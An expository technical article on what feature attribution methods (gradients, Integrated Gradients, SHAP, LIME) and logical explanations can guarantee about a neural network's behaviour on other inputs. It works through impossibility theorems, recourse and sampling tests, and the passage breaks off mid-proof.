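# What Feature Attributions and Logical Explanations Can Guarantee About a Neural Network

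## What does an attribution map say, and what would count as a guarantee?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Given a model and an input, an attribution method gives each input feature a score that represents its part in the prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the entries on a loan application. For images, practitioners usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. Attribution methods are usually applied to neural networks, because nobody can work out the reasons for a prediction by looking at a few million weights.

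People usually use attribution scores to draw conclusions about what the model would return for inputs other than the one it has just classified. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. Similarly, a loan applicant who sees a large score beside "income" will suppose that a higher income would have helped. Whether the scores support such conclusions depends on how the methods compute them. Separate work on logical explanations looks for feature values that provably suffice for the prediction.

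### Score, threshold and margin

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, computes a score $s(x)$, and labels the input "positive" when the score is above a threshold, which can always be shifted to 0. A network with many classes computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is how far the predicted class's score lies above the threshold or, with many classes, above the next-highest score. A change to the input must eliminate the whole margin to change the predicted class.

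About the smallest neural network that can serve as an example is a single threshold unit with three inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 0 and 1, and the score

$$s = 2a + b + c - 2.5.$$

At the input (1,1,1) the score is 1.5, so the answer is positive and the margin is 1.5.

A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input, so it limits how quickly a margin can shrink. A function $s$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $|s(x) - s(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$ for every pair of inputs. For the threshold unit, with Euclidean distance, the smallest such constant is the length of the weight vector (2,1,1), which is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45. Dividing the margin by this constant gives 0.61, so no input closer than that to (1,1,1) can be classified as negative. The bound is conservative because it has to hold even in the direction where the score falls fastest.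 In other directions the input can sometimes move further safely. For example, moving $b$ all the way to 0 is a step of length 1, and the unit's output is still positive.

### Four attribution methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear image score, where the size of each weight shows directly how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, so near one chosen image they replaced it with its tangent plane (the first-order Taylor approximation) and used the slopes of that plane as the weights:

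$$\text{Gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Their map shows the absolute value of the slope at each pixel, and computing it takes only one backward pass through the network. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the saliency map in this form. It describes a bright pixel as one where a small change would most change the prediction. It also says the network is "looking at" such a pixel, which is a looser idea that does not follow from the derivative.

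A gradient is local, so it can miss the effect of a large change in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the counterexample $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although moving $x$ back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

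Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from baseline to input and accumulates each feature's slope on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the counterexample, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. On a real network, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

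SHAP takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team. The payoff $v(S)$ of a set of features $S$ is the model's expected output when the features in $S$ keep their present values and the others vary. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is

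$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that, when features are added in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the score is the feature's average contribution over all orders.

"The others vary" can mean more than one thing. Lundberg and Lee define the payoff by a conditional expectation, in which the free features follow their distribution given the fixed ones. To make the computation feasible, they then let the free features vary independently of the fixed ones, and most software does the same. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two payoffs agree only when the features are independent of each other, so "SHAP" can refer to at least two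 sets of scores for the same prediction. The sum also runs over every subset of features, so exact evaluation is generally infeasible for an arbitrary model with more than about 20 features, and practical tools sample instead.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, computes attributions without derivatives or game theory. It generates variants of the input by switching parts of it off, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image. It then runs the model on each variant and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a fit that is faithful near one input need not be faithful elsewhere, and that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful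 linear fit. They suggest measuring the quality of the fit on the sampled variants, which is worth doing but leaves variants outside the sample unchecked.

### What the axioms fix

Attribution maps have no ground truth to be checked against. When a map looks wrong, either the method or the model may be at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would separate the two, so they argued from axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes this approach as specifying properties that an attribution method must have. If the list is strong enough, only one method may satisfy it.

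Two axioms matter most for what follows. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus its expected output on the baseline. In the notation of Bilodeau and colleagues, where $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is a baseline distribution (which may be a single point),

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

Completeness lets a reader treat each score as a share of a total. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls it a complete accounting of the change in the function's value. SHAP is always complete. Integrated Gradients is complete if the model has a finite Lipschitz constant and a derivative at almost every point of each straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that it is complete for any function differentiable almost everywhere, but later work, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, showed that this is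 false in general. Neither the gradient nor LIME is complete.

Bilodeau and colleagues call an attribution method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, each feature $i$ gets the score it would get if $f_i$ were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear in this sense. Sundararajan and colleagues instead use "linearity" to mean that the attribution of a weighted sum of two networks is the same weighted sum of their attributions.

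Put the two axioms together and a sum of one-feature functions leaves the method no freedom at all. The score of feature $j$ has to be

$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\, f_j(X_j).$$

This formula uses only the value of $f_j$ at the present input and its average over the baseline, so the behaviour of $f_j$ anywhere else doesn't affect the score. For example, the earlier function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ and the straight line $x/2$ both equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 2$, so every complete method gives both a score of 1. But if $x$ drops to 1.5, the first function stays at 1 while the second falls to 0.75. Completeness and linearity hold in both cases, but they constrain only the scores, not the model's behaviour on other inputs, even nearby ones. For model classes as rich as neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that scores obeying both axioms can leave a user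 no better off than guessing about that behaviour.

The baseline makes attribution scores depend on parts of the model that the user may not have asked about. Sarpong and Commey work through the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1,1). Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0,0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1,0). The model and prediction are the same, and both answers are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline. In a controlled test, reported in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a small bump in a two-dimensional function around a circle, always far from the input being explained. The Integrated Gradients scores at that input changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the input.

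### What counts as a guarantee

Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about other inputs needs a guarantee in the strict sense, meaning a statement about the model that must be true whenever the method returns the explanation. A high benchmark score is not enough, nor is an axiom that the attribution scores satisfy. The gradient comes close because it determines the model's behaviour for small enough changes to the input, but nobody can tell how small those changes must be without further facts about the model.

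The literature uses the word for several different things, and they support very different conclusions.

| Guarantee | About | Inputs covered | Certain or probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain features, held fixed, settle the class | the model | all inputs that share the fixed values | certain |
| The same, within a stated radius | the model | a ball around one input | certain |
| Certain features, held fixed, keep the class for a stated share of inputs | the model | a distribution | probable |
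| A sampling test finds no response to a feature | the model | a range of that feature around one input | probable |
| Similar inputs get similar attribution maps | the map | all inputs | certain |

In the threshold unit, if $a$ and $c$ are held at 1, the score is at least 0.5 whatever value $b$ takes, so fixing these two features guarantees the class. Researchers who apply logic to machine learning call such a set an abductive explanation if no smaller part of it guarantees the class. If only $a$ is held at 1, and $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, the unit outputs "positive" in three cases out of four. That can be useful to know, but it doesn't guarantee the class of the next input.

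For real networks, recent work mostly settles for guarantees that hold only within a ball around the input. *FAME* (2026) defines an explanation as a set of features which, when held at their present values, leaves no counterexample in a chosen region around the input. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses a similar definition with an explicit distance and radius, and points out that the full set of features always qualifies. The prediction cannot change when every feature is fixed, so a guarantee can be true but uninformative.

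The uncertainty in the sampling test is about whether the test has missed something, whereas in the three-in-four figure it was about which input turns up. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if a model's Lipschitz constant is known, evaluating the model at enough random points will detect, with any desired probability short of certainty, whether the output responds to a feature by more than a chosen amount. The Lipschitz constant makes this possible by ruling out spikes so narrow that every sample could miss them.

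The stability of an attribution map does not by itself support any conclusion about the classifier. One of Sarpong and Commey's axioms is a Lipschitz condition on the attribution, which requires the distance between two maps to be at most a constant times the distance between their inputs. A method that returned the same map for every input would satisfy this condition with a constant of 0, even if that map were uninformative.

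### A case where the scores do settle the matter

The threshold unit is a best case for attribution. The slopes of its score are 2, 1 and 1 everywhere, so Integrated Gradients from the zero baseline gives (2,1,1). These attributions sum to 4, which is the difference between the score at the input (1.5) and at the baseline (−2.5), as completeness requires. SHAP gives the same attributions from the same baseline, by a formula for linear models in Lundberg and Lee, and so does a LIME fit with a constant term and no penalty on the coefficients.

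Because the model is linear, setting a feature to 0 lowers the score by exactly that feature's attribution, whatever the values of the other features. So a group of features can be set to 0 without changing the class if and only if their attributions add up to less than the margin, which is 1.5 here. Features $b$ and $c$ each have an attribution of 1, so either can be set to 0 alone, but setting both to 0 lowers the score by 2 and changes the class. Feature $a$ has an attribution of 2, so setting it to 0 changes the class by itself. We therefore know with certainty how the unit classifies these modified inputs without running it on them.

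The rule needs the margin, which the attribution map does not provide. If the unit's threshold rises by 1, the score becomes $2a + b + c - 3.5$. The attributions are still (2,1,1), but the margin is now 0.5, and dropping any one feature changes the decision. Completeness fixes the difference between two outputs, not the distance to the threshold. With more than two classes, the margin also depends on the runner-up's score, which an attribution of the winning class's score leaves out.

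The baseline has to match the question too. Suppose SHAP's baseline is a distribution in which every feature averages ½. By the same linear formula, the scores become (1, ½, ½), and those of $b$ and $c$ sum to 1, which is less than the margin of 1.5. A reader who applied the rule would wrongly conclude that both can drop to 0, since the model's score at (1,0,0) is −0.5. The attributions do establish that $b$ and $c$ can both move to ½.

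The last condition is that the model itself is linear (the linearity axiom is about the attribution method), and real networks, unlike the example, don't meet it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which a single ReLU can compute, at the input (1,3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each of them ½. If we turn this function into a classifier with a threshold of 0.25, the margin is 0.75. Under either set of scores, the rule allows $x_2$ to drop to 0. But the minimum of 1 and 0 is 0, which is below the threshold, so the class changes and the rule fails. Does a similar rule hold for nonlinear networks, and what would we have to know about the network, besides its attribution map, to establish it?

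## Can Integrated Gradients or SHAP tell us how a network behaves on other inputs?

No such rule works for nonlinear networks in general if it uses only SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores, or those scores and the margin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the scores of any complete and linear method can leave a user no better than random guessing at judging how a network behaves near the input. They released the proof as a preprint in December 2022 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024.

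### Two networks with the same score

The problem already shows up in networks with a single input $t$. Let the baseline be 0, let the input to be explained be $t = 1$, and compare

$$f(t) = t \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(t) = 1.5\,\text{ReLU}(t) - 2.5\,\text{ReLU}(t - 0.8).$$

The function $g$ is a small ReLU network with two hidden units. It rises with slope 1.5 until $t = 0.8$, where it reaches 1.2, and then falls with slope −1 to a value of 1 at $t = 1$. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives both a score of 1. Integrated Gradients gets this score for $g$ by averaging the slope from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$: $0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 1$. SHAP gets it directly, because a single feature can be added in only one order.

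At $t = 1.1$, $f$ outputs 1.1 and $g$ outputs 0.9. If $t$ is an applicant's income on some scale and the bank approves loans when the output is above 0.95, it approves the applicant at $t = 1$ with either network, by a margin of 0.05. After a small raise to $t = 1.1$, the bank still approves the loan if it uses $f$ but refuses it if it uses $g$. An applicant who knows the score, the margin, and the outputs at the input and the baseline cannot tell which network the bank is using.

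The same problem arises with more features. Suppose the network adds either $f(x_1)$ or $g(x_1)$ to a fixed sum of one-feature functions of $x_2, \dots, x_n$. By linearity, each feature gets the score it would get alone, so swapping $f$ for $g$ leaves every score unchanged.

### Reading a score as a hypothesis test

To turn this into a theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the network near the input $x$. For instance, $H_0$ might be that the output rises when a feature increases slightly, and $H_1$ that it falls. Each hypothesis is a set of models, namely all those that behave in the stated way. The user looks at the attribution $\Phi(m, x)$ of the unknown model $m$ and picks a hypothesis, possibly with some randomness. Write $h(\Phi)$ for the probability of picking $H_1$ after seeing the map $\Phi$. The quality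 of the test then comes down to two numbers:

$$\text{Specificity} = \inf_{m \in H_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(m,x))\big], \qquad \text{Sensitivity} = \inf_{m \in H_1} h(\Phi(m,x)).$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly picking $H_0$, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly picking $H_1$. Both are worst cases over models because they are defined by an infimum (the lowest value over the set). A test that is right about almost every model in $H_0$ but always wrong about one has a specificity of 0.

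Someone who ignores the map and picks $H_1$ with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$. Guessing thus always achieves a sum of exactly 1, and a test has to beat that sum to be worth anything. For every complete and linear method, and every rule $h$ the user might apply to its scores, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}.$$

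The two one-input networks show why. Near the input, $f$ rises, so it belongs to $H_0$, and $g$ falls, so it belongs to $H_1$, but both get the score 1. A user who sees that score therefore picks $H_1$ with the same probability $p = h(1)$ for both networks. So the sensitivity is at most $p$, because of $g$, and the specificity is at most $1 - p$, because of $f$. This holds whether the user looks at the sign of the score, its size or its rank, or trains another network to interpret the map.

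### The assumptions and the proof

Extending this argument to other pairs of behaviours requires two networks that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. Two assumptions guarantee that such networks exist.

One assumption is that the class of models is rich enough that a function's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks easily meet this assumption because they can compute functions made of straight pieces with different slopes. Linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. This is why the threshold unit's attribution scores did determine how it classified other inputs.

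The other assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Otherwise, changing the function outside it could not affect the score.

The construction itself is short. Let $u(t)$ be the behaviour we want within a distance $\delta$ of the input $x$, and let $\phi$ be the score we want the network to receive. Take a function that is zero throughout the neighbourhood and grows outside it,

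$$w(t) = \text{ReLU}(x - \delta - t) + \text{ReLU}(t - x - \delta),$$

and consider the model $m(t) = u(t) + c\,w(t)$. Near the input it behaves exactly like $u$, whatever the value of $c$. By completeness, its score is

$$m(x) - \mathbb{E}\,m(X) = u(x) - \mathbb{E}\,u(X) - c\,\mathbb{E}\,w(X),$$

where $X$ follows the baseline distribution. As long as the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood, $\mathbb{E}\,w(X)$ is positive, and we get the score $\phi$ by choosing

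$$c = \frac{u(x) - \mathbb{E}\,u(X) - \phi}{\mathbb{E}\,w(X)}.$$

This recipe produces the function $g$. We want the function to follow the falling line $u(t) = 2 - t$ near $x = 1$, with $\delta = 0.2$, a baseline of 0 and a target score of 1. Then $w(0) = 0.8$ and $c = (1 - 2 - 1)/0.8 = -2.5$. The result is $2 - t - 2.5\,(0.8 - t) = 1.5t$ between 0 and 0.8, and $2 - t$ from there to 1.2, as in $g$.

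With several features, we can do the same for each one and add up the results, because linearity keeps the scores from interfering with each other. Any such additive behaviour near the input is therefore compatible with any attribution map, and one pair of networks with the same map is enough to cap the sum of sensitivity and specificity at 1.

The theorem assumes that the baseline is outside the neighbourhood, so we can avoid it by moving the baseline closer to the input, but this is not very useful. If we move the baseline from 0 to 0.9, the score of $f$ becomes $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and the score of $g$ becomes $1 - 1.1 = -0.1$, so the signs now match the slopes. But each score is just the difference between the outputs at 1 and at 0.9, which we could get by running the network at 0.9. For questions about changes smaller than 0.1, the baseline is outside the neighbourhood and the theorem applies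 again. Common baselines, such as an all-black image, are far from the input.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, meaning a change that a person could make to get a different decision. To decide whether to raise or lower a feature, the loan applicant needs to know whether raising it would make the output rise or fall, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing.

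The other is finding spurious features, ones that a model should not be using. Suppose an auditor worries that an X-ray classifier responds to a hospital's label in the corner of the image, and takes a score near zero as evidence that it doesn't. The same recipe gives a function that defeats this inference, again for the input 1 and the baseline 0:

$$p(t) = t + 1.25\,\text{ReLU}(0.8 - t).$$

The function $p$ starts at 1, falls to 0.8 at $t = 0.8$ and returns to 1 at $t = 1$. Its score is 0, although near the input it rises as steeply as $f$ does. The opposite error is just as easy to produce with $q(t) = -1.25\,\text{ReLU}(0.8 - t)$, which rises from −1 to 0 at $t = 0.8$ and then stays flat. Its score is 1, although small changes to the input have no effect on its output. The researchers who took near-zero scores to mean that a clinical trial's eligibility criterion had no effect were relying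 on their model not behaving like $p$.

The sign of the score can also be wrong for functions that nobody bent on purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for simple polynomial models, it is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The parabola $t^2$ illustrates how this happens. If the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is ⅓, so every complete method gives the input $x$ a score of $x^2 - ⅓$. At $x = 0.5$ the score is about −0.08, although the output rises with $t$ there. At $x = -0.9$ the score is 0.48, although the output falls. If we use the sign of the score to predict whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output, we are wrong on exactly half of the interval. The score correctly compares the output with the average, but whether an output is above average has little to do with whether it is rising or falling.

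### Are trained networks any better?

One could object that nobody trains networks to fool their users. The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, so a test could fail on $g$ and still work well on every deployed network.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in most settings. These were ordinary trained networks, so the objection is much weaker, at least for the kind of networks people were training on such data in 2022. Simpler methods did better on some of the tabular tasks, which shows that attributions could answer those questions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore did not fail on those tasks just because the networks were hard to predict.

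This result holds in most cases, not all, and ten networks per dataset is a modest sample. In some applications, SHAP scores may well indicate the local direction of change reliably. But the map does not show whether they do so for a given network, so a user would have to check separately, for instance by running the network on changed inputs.

The results may be poor partly because users apply SHAP to the wrong question. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular attribution methods all fit a linear approximation to the model, but differ in which inputs they fit it to and how they measure the error. The gradient uses inputs vanishingly close to the original. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, uses scaled-down copies of the input. KernelSHAP, the sampling version of SHAP, uses copies of the input with some features set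 to zero.

In one experiment, Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, using 2,938 observations from the World Health Organization. For 100 test inputs, they changed the features that each method ranked lowest, since changing unimportant features should hardly affect the output. When they set these features to zero, a group of methods that included LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the best rankings. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did best. They found the same pattern on a second dataset, of applications for home-equity credit.

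So SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores did carry some information about how trained networks behave on other inputs, specifically those where features had been replaced by the baseline value. An applicant wondering about a small raise needs to know the effect of a small change, which is closer to the noise test. However, these experiments compare seven methods with one another, and the best of the seven could still be wrong quite often.

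### Why the gradient gets small changes right

The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. At $t = 1$ the gradient of $f$ is 1 and that of $g$ is −1, so the sign correctly distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient passes their test for small enough changes, as expected of a derivative.

How small is small enough depends on the model, and the proof picks the size of the change separately for each one. No single size works for all of them. Consider the family of functions

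$$t - 2\,\text{ReLU}(t - 1 - \eta)$$

for different positive values of $\eta$. All of them have a slope of 1 at $t = 1$, but each starts to fall once $t$ passes $1 + \eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the output at $t = 1.1$ is $1.1 - 0.18 = 0.92$, which is lower than the output of 1 at the input. With $\eta = 0.2$, the output at the same point is 1.1. A user who wants to know about a change of 0.1 sees the same gradient in both cases and gets opposite results.

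Restricting the models to smooth functions is not enough to fix this. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that gradients are uninformative over the class of all polynomials, because some polynomial will match any given value and gradient at the input and also pass through any finite list of other points. The paper also proves that gradients are informative for functions whose gradients are smooth and bounded.

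### Would a different attribution method help?

Complete methods are poor at local questions, and the gradient doesn't describe larger changes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that, for piecewise-linear models, which include ReLU networks, no map with one score per feature can in general combine the strengths of both. Such a map would have to stay the same as long as the input stays within one linear piece, as the gradient does. It would also have to be complete in a broad sense, meaning that some formula can use the map and the input to recover either the model's output or the difference between that output and the output at a baseline. A linear function of $D$ features has $D$ weights and a constant term, so $D$ scores are one too few.

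Their example of how Integrated Gradients fails is a function of two features that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. The baseline is (0,0).

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 and 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 3 and 1 |

At all three inputs the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. The scores, however, rank $x_2$ first, then put the two level, then rank $x_1$ first, because they also include the stretch near the baseline where $x_2$ had the steeper slope. Srinivas and Fleuret set their function to zero when only one feature is above 1. That makes it jump, so no ReLU network can compute it exactly. But the example does not depend on the jump. The network

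$$x_1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + 3x_2 - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

matches it in both of the regions that matter and gives the same table. As this network is a sum of one-feature functions, SHAP gives the same table as well.

Srinivas and Fleuret address this by scoring the constant terms (biases) inside the network as well as the features. For a ReLU network, the feature and bias scores add up exactly to the output, which restores completeness. However, the explanation is no longer a list of one score per feature.

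Han and colleagues prove a more general form of this limit, which they call the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose we approximate a model by a simpler one, such as a linear function, and let $d$ be the largest error that the best possible approximation makes anywhere in the input space. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in another. This is because the explanation is itself one of the candidate approximations, so it must have an error of at least $d$ at some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input will do. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, every straight line through the origin misses $g$ by at least 0.22 somewhere. The line $1.5t$ fits $g$ perfectly up to $t = 0.8$ but is off by 0.5 at $t = 1$. The theorem is weaker than the result by Bilodeau and colleagues, because the bad neighbourhood may lie somewhere the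 user has no interest in, but it applies to any method that fits a simple model, whether complete or not.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. Recourse here means changing the input by at most a distance $\delta$ so that the output improves by at least $\tau$. A method is recourse sensitive if, wherever such a change is possible, the attribution points in the direction of one. It is robust if the attribution varies continuously with the input.

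The parabola $x^2$ again shows why. Suppose the user wants to raise the output by 0.5 and can change the input by at most 1. When the input is above 0.25, only increasing it works, so the attribution must be positive. When the input is below −0.25, only decreasing it works, so the attribution must be negative. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere from −0.25 to 0.25. At that point it gives the user no direction, even though either direction would work.

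Fokkema and colleagues found the same thing with a checker they built for profile photos. It accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, measured by the squared difference between their average pixel values. Darkening the background could have fixed one rejected picture, but the maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were zero at every pixel. SHAP gave every pixel a barely noticeable negative value, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value. Following any of these maps would not have changed the result.

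Recourse sensitivity alone is easy to achieve. A method can find the nearest input that gets the desired result and point towards it, but then two nearly identical applicants may get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when it conflicts with giving similar applicants similar advice. They show that there is no conflict if the set of acceptable inputs is convex, as it is for a linear classifier. They also suggest returning a set of directions instead of a single one.

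Fokkema and colleagues compare a single model's attributions at different inputs, whereas the theorem on SHAP and Integrated Gradients, by Bilodeau and colleagues, is about different models at the same input. Giving up continuity avoids the theorem of Fokkema and colleagues, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to complete and linear methods.

### Asking the model directly

Running the network at $t = 1.1$ is a much easier way to tell $f$ from $g$, and anyone who can compute an Integrated Gradients score can do it. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model and then evaluating it on inputs that bear on that question.

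One evaluation of the model answers a question about a single input, but for questions about a range of inputs they propose random sampling and prove how well it works. To test whether the output responds to $d$ features as they vary over a box with sides of length $\delta$, with the other features fixed, we evaluate the model at $n$ random points in the box. We report a response if any output differs from the output at the original input. If the model doesn't respond to these features, we never report a response, so the specificity is 1.

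For the sensitivity, we need a Lipschitz constant $L$, here in the sense that changing every feature by at most $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$. Suppose that somewhere in the box the output differs from the original by at least $\varepsilon$. Then it must still differ at every point whose features are all within $\varepsilon/L$ of that place. Those points form a smaller box with sides of length $2\varepsilon/L$, which takes up a share $(2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^d$ of the full one. All $n$ samples have to miss it for the test to fail, so

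$$\text{Sensitivity} \ge 1 - \left[1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{d}\right]^{n}.$$

As the number of samples grows, this approaches 1 and the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 2, while for SHAP the sum can't exceed 1. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the test uses outputs at other inputs and a Lipschitz constant, neither of which is in the attribution map.

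The number of evaluations needed depends heavily on the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features that takes about 20,000 evaluations. The formula gives a similar figure if the small box is 0.4 times as wide as the full one and we want a 90% chance of detecting the response.

| Features varied together | Evaluations, largest response well inside the box | Evaluations, largest response at a corner |
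|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 224 | 7,195 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22.5 million |
| 20 | about 209 million | about 220 trillion |

The last column is needed because the proof assumes that the largest response occurs inside the box, with room on all sides. If it occurs at a corner, only half of the small box's width is available for each feature, and the ratio in the formula drops from $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ to $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. With ten features, this multiplies the number of evaluations by about a thousand. This case is plausible, since a model that rises steadily with every feature has its largest output at a corner.

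Sampling takes few evaluations when the question is about one feature. Even the corner case needs only 11, fewer than the 20 to 300 gradient evaluations that Sundararajan and colleagues use for a single Integrated Gradients map. Sampling is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels varying together. The Lipschitz constant matters as much as the number of features, since an estimate of $L$ that is twice the true value halves the ratio and, with ten features, multiplies the number of evaluations by about a thousand.

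## Under what assumptions does an attribution support a conclusion about other inputs?

A loan applicant usually cannot run the bank's network on changed inputs. She may have only the decision, the score and an attribution, so any conclusion about other inputs must also rest on what she already knows about the network. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados, Bhattacharjee, Bordt and von Luxburg) works out how much she needs to know.

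### Explanations as a way to rule out models

Günther and colleagues describe prior knowledge as a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that includes the model. The class might contain every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, or every decision tree of depth at most three. Once the user sees the prediction at $x_0$, the only remaining candidates are the functions with that output at $x_0$, which form the set $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation narrows this set to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that also have the same explanation as the model at $x_0$.

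An attribution that rules out only a few functions provides little support for conclusions about other inputs. A decision tree compares single features to thresholds, so its output is constant inside boxes and its gradient is zero everywhere except on their boundaries. A zero gradient at $x_0$ therefore rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at $x_0$. The remaining trees can still behave in practically any way a tree can.

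So Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it makes the class less complex:

$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}).$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes as a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. To compute it, we draw $n$ random inputs, toss a coin to give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, and look for the function in the class whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that match:

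$$R_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_x\, \mathbb E_\sigma \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i).$$

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels has complexity 1. A single function has complexity 0, because it matches labels chosen by coin toss no better than chance.

For example, suppose the user knows that the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, that inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and that the output at $x_0 = 0$ is 0. With one random input $t$, the best line has slope 1 or −1 and a match of $|t|$, which averages ½. The gradient is the slope, so once the user has it, only one line remains and the complexity drops from ½ to 0. An "explanation" that repeats the prediction, or names the applicant's largest feature without using the model, leaves the complexity at ½.

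### Why the gradient is uninformative about smooth functions in general

The gradient is not informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable and has outputs between −1 and 1. The proof shows that functions with that gradient can fit random labels just as well as functions without it.

1. Draw $n$ random inputs and label them by coin toss. With probability 1, none of them is exactly $x_0$, so none lies within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of it.
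2. Take any function $g$ that has the right output at $x_0$, whatever its gradient there.
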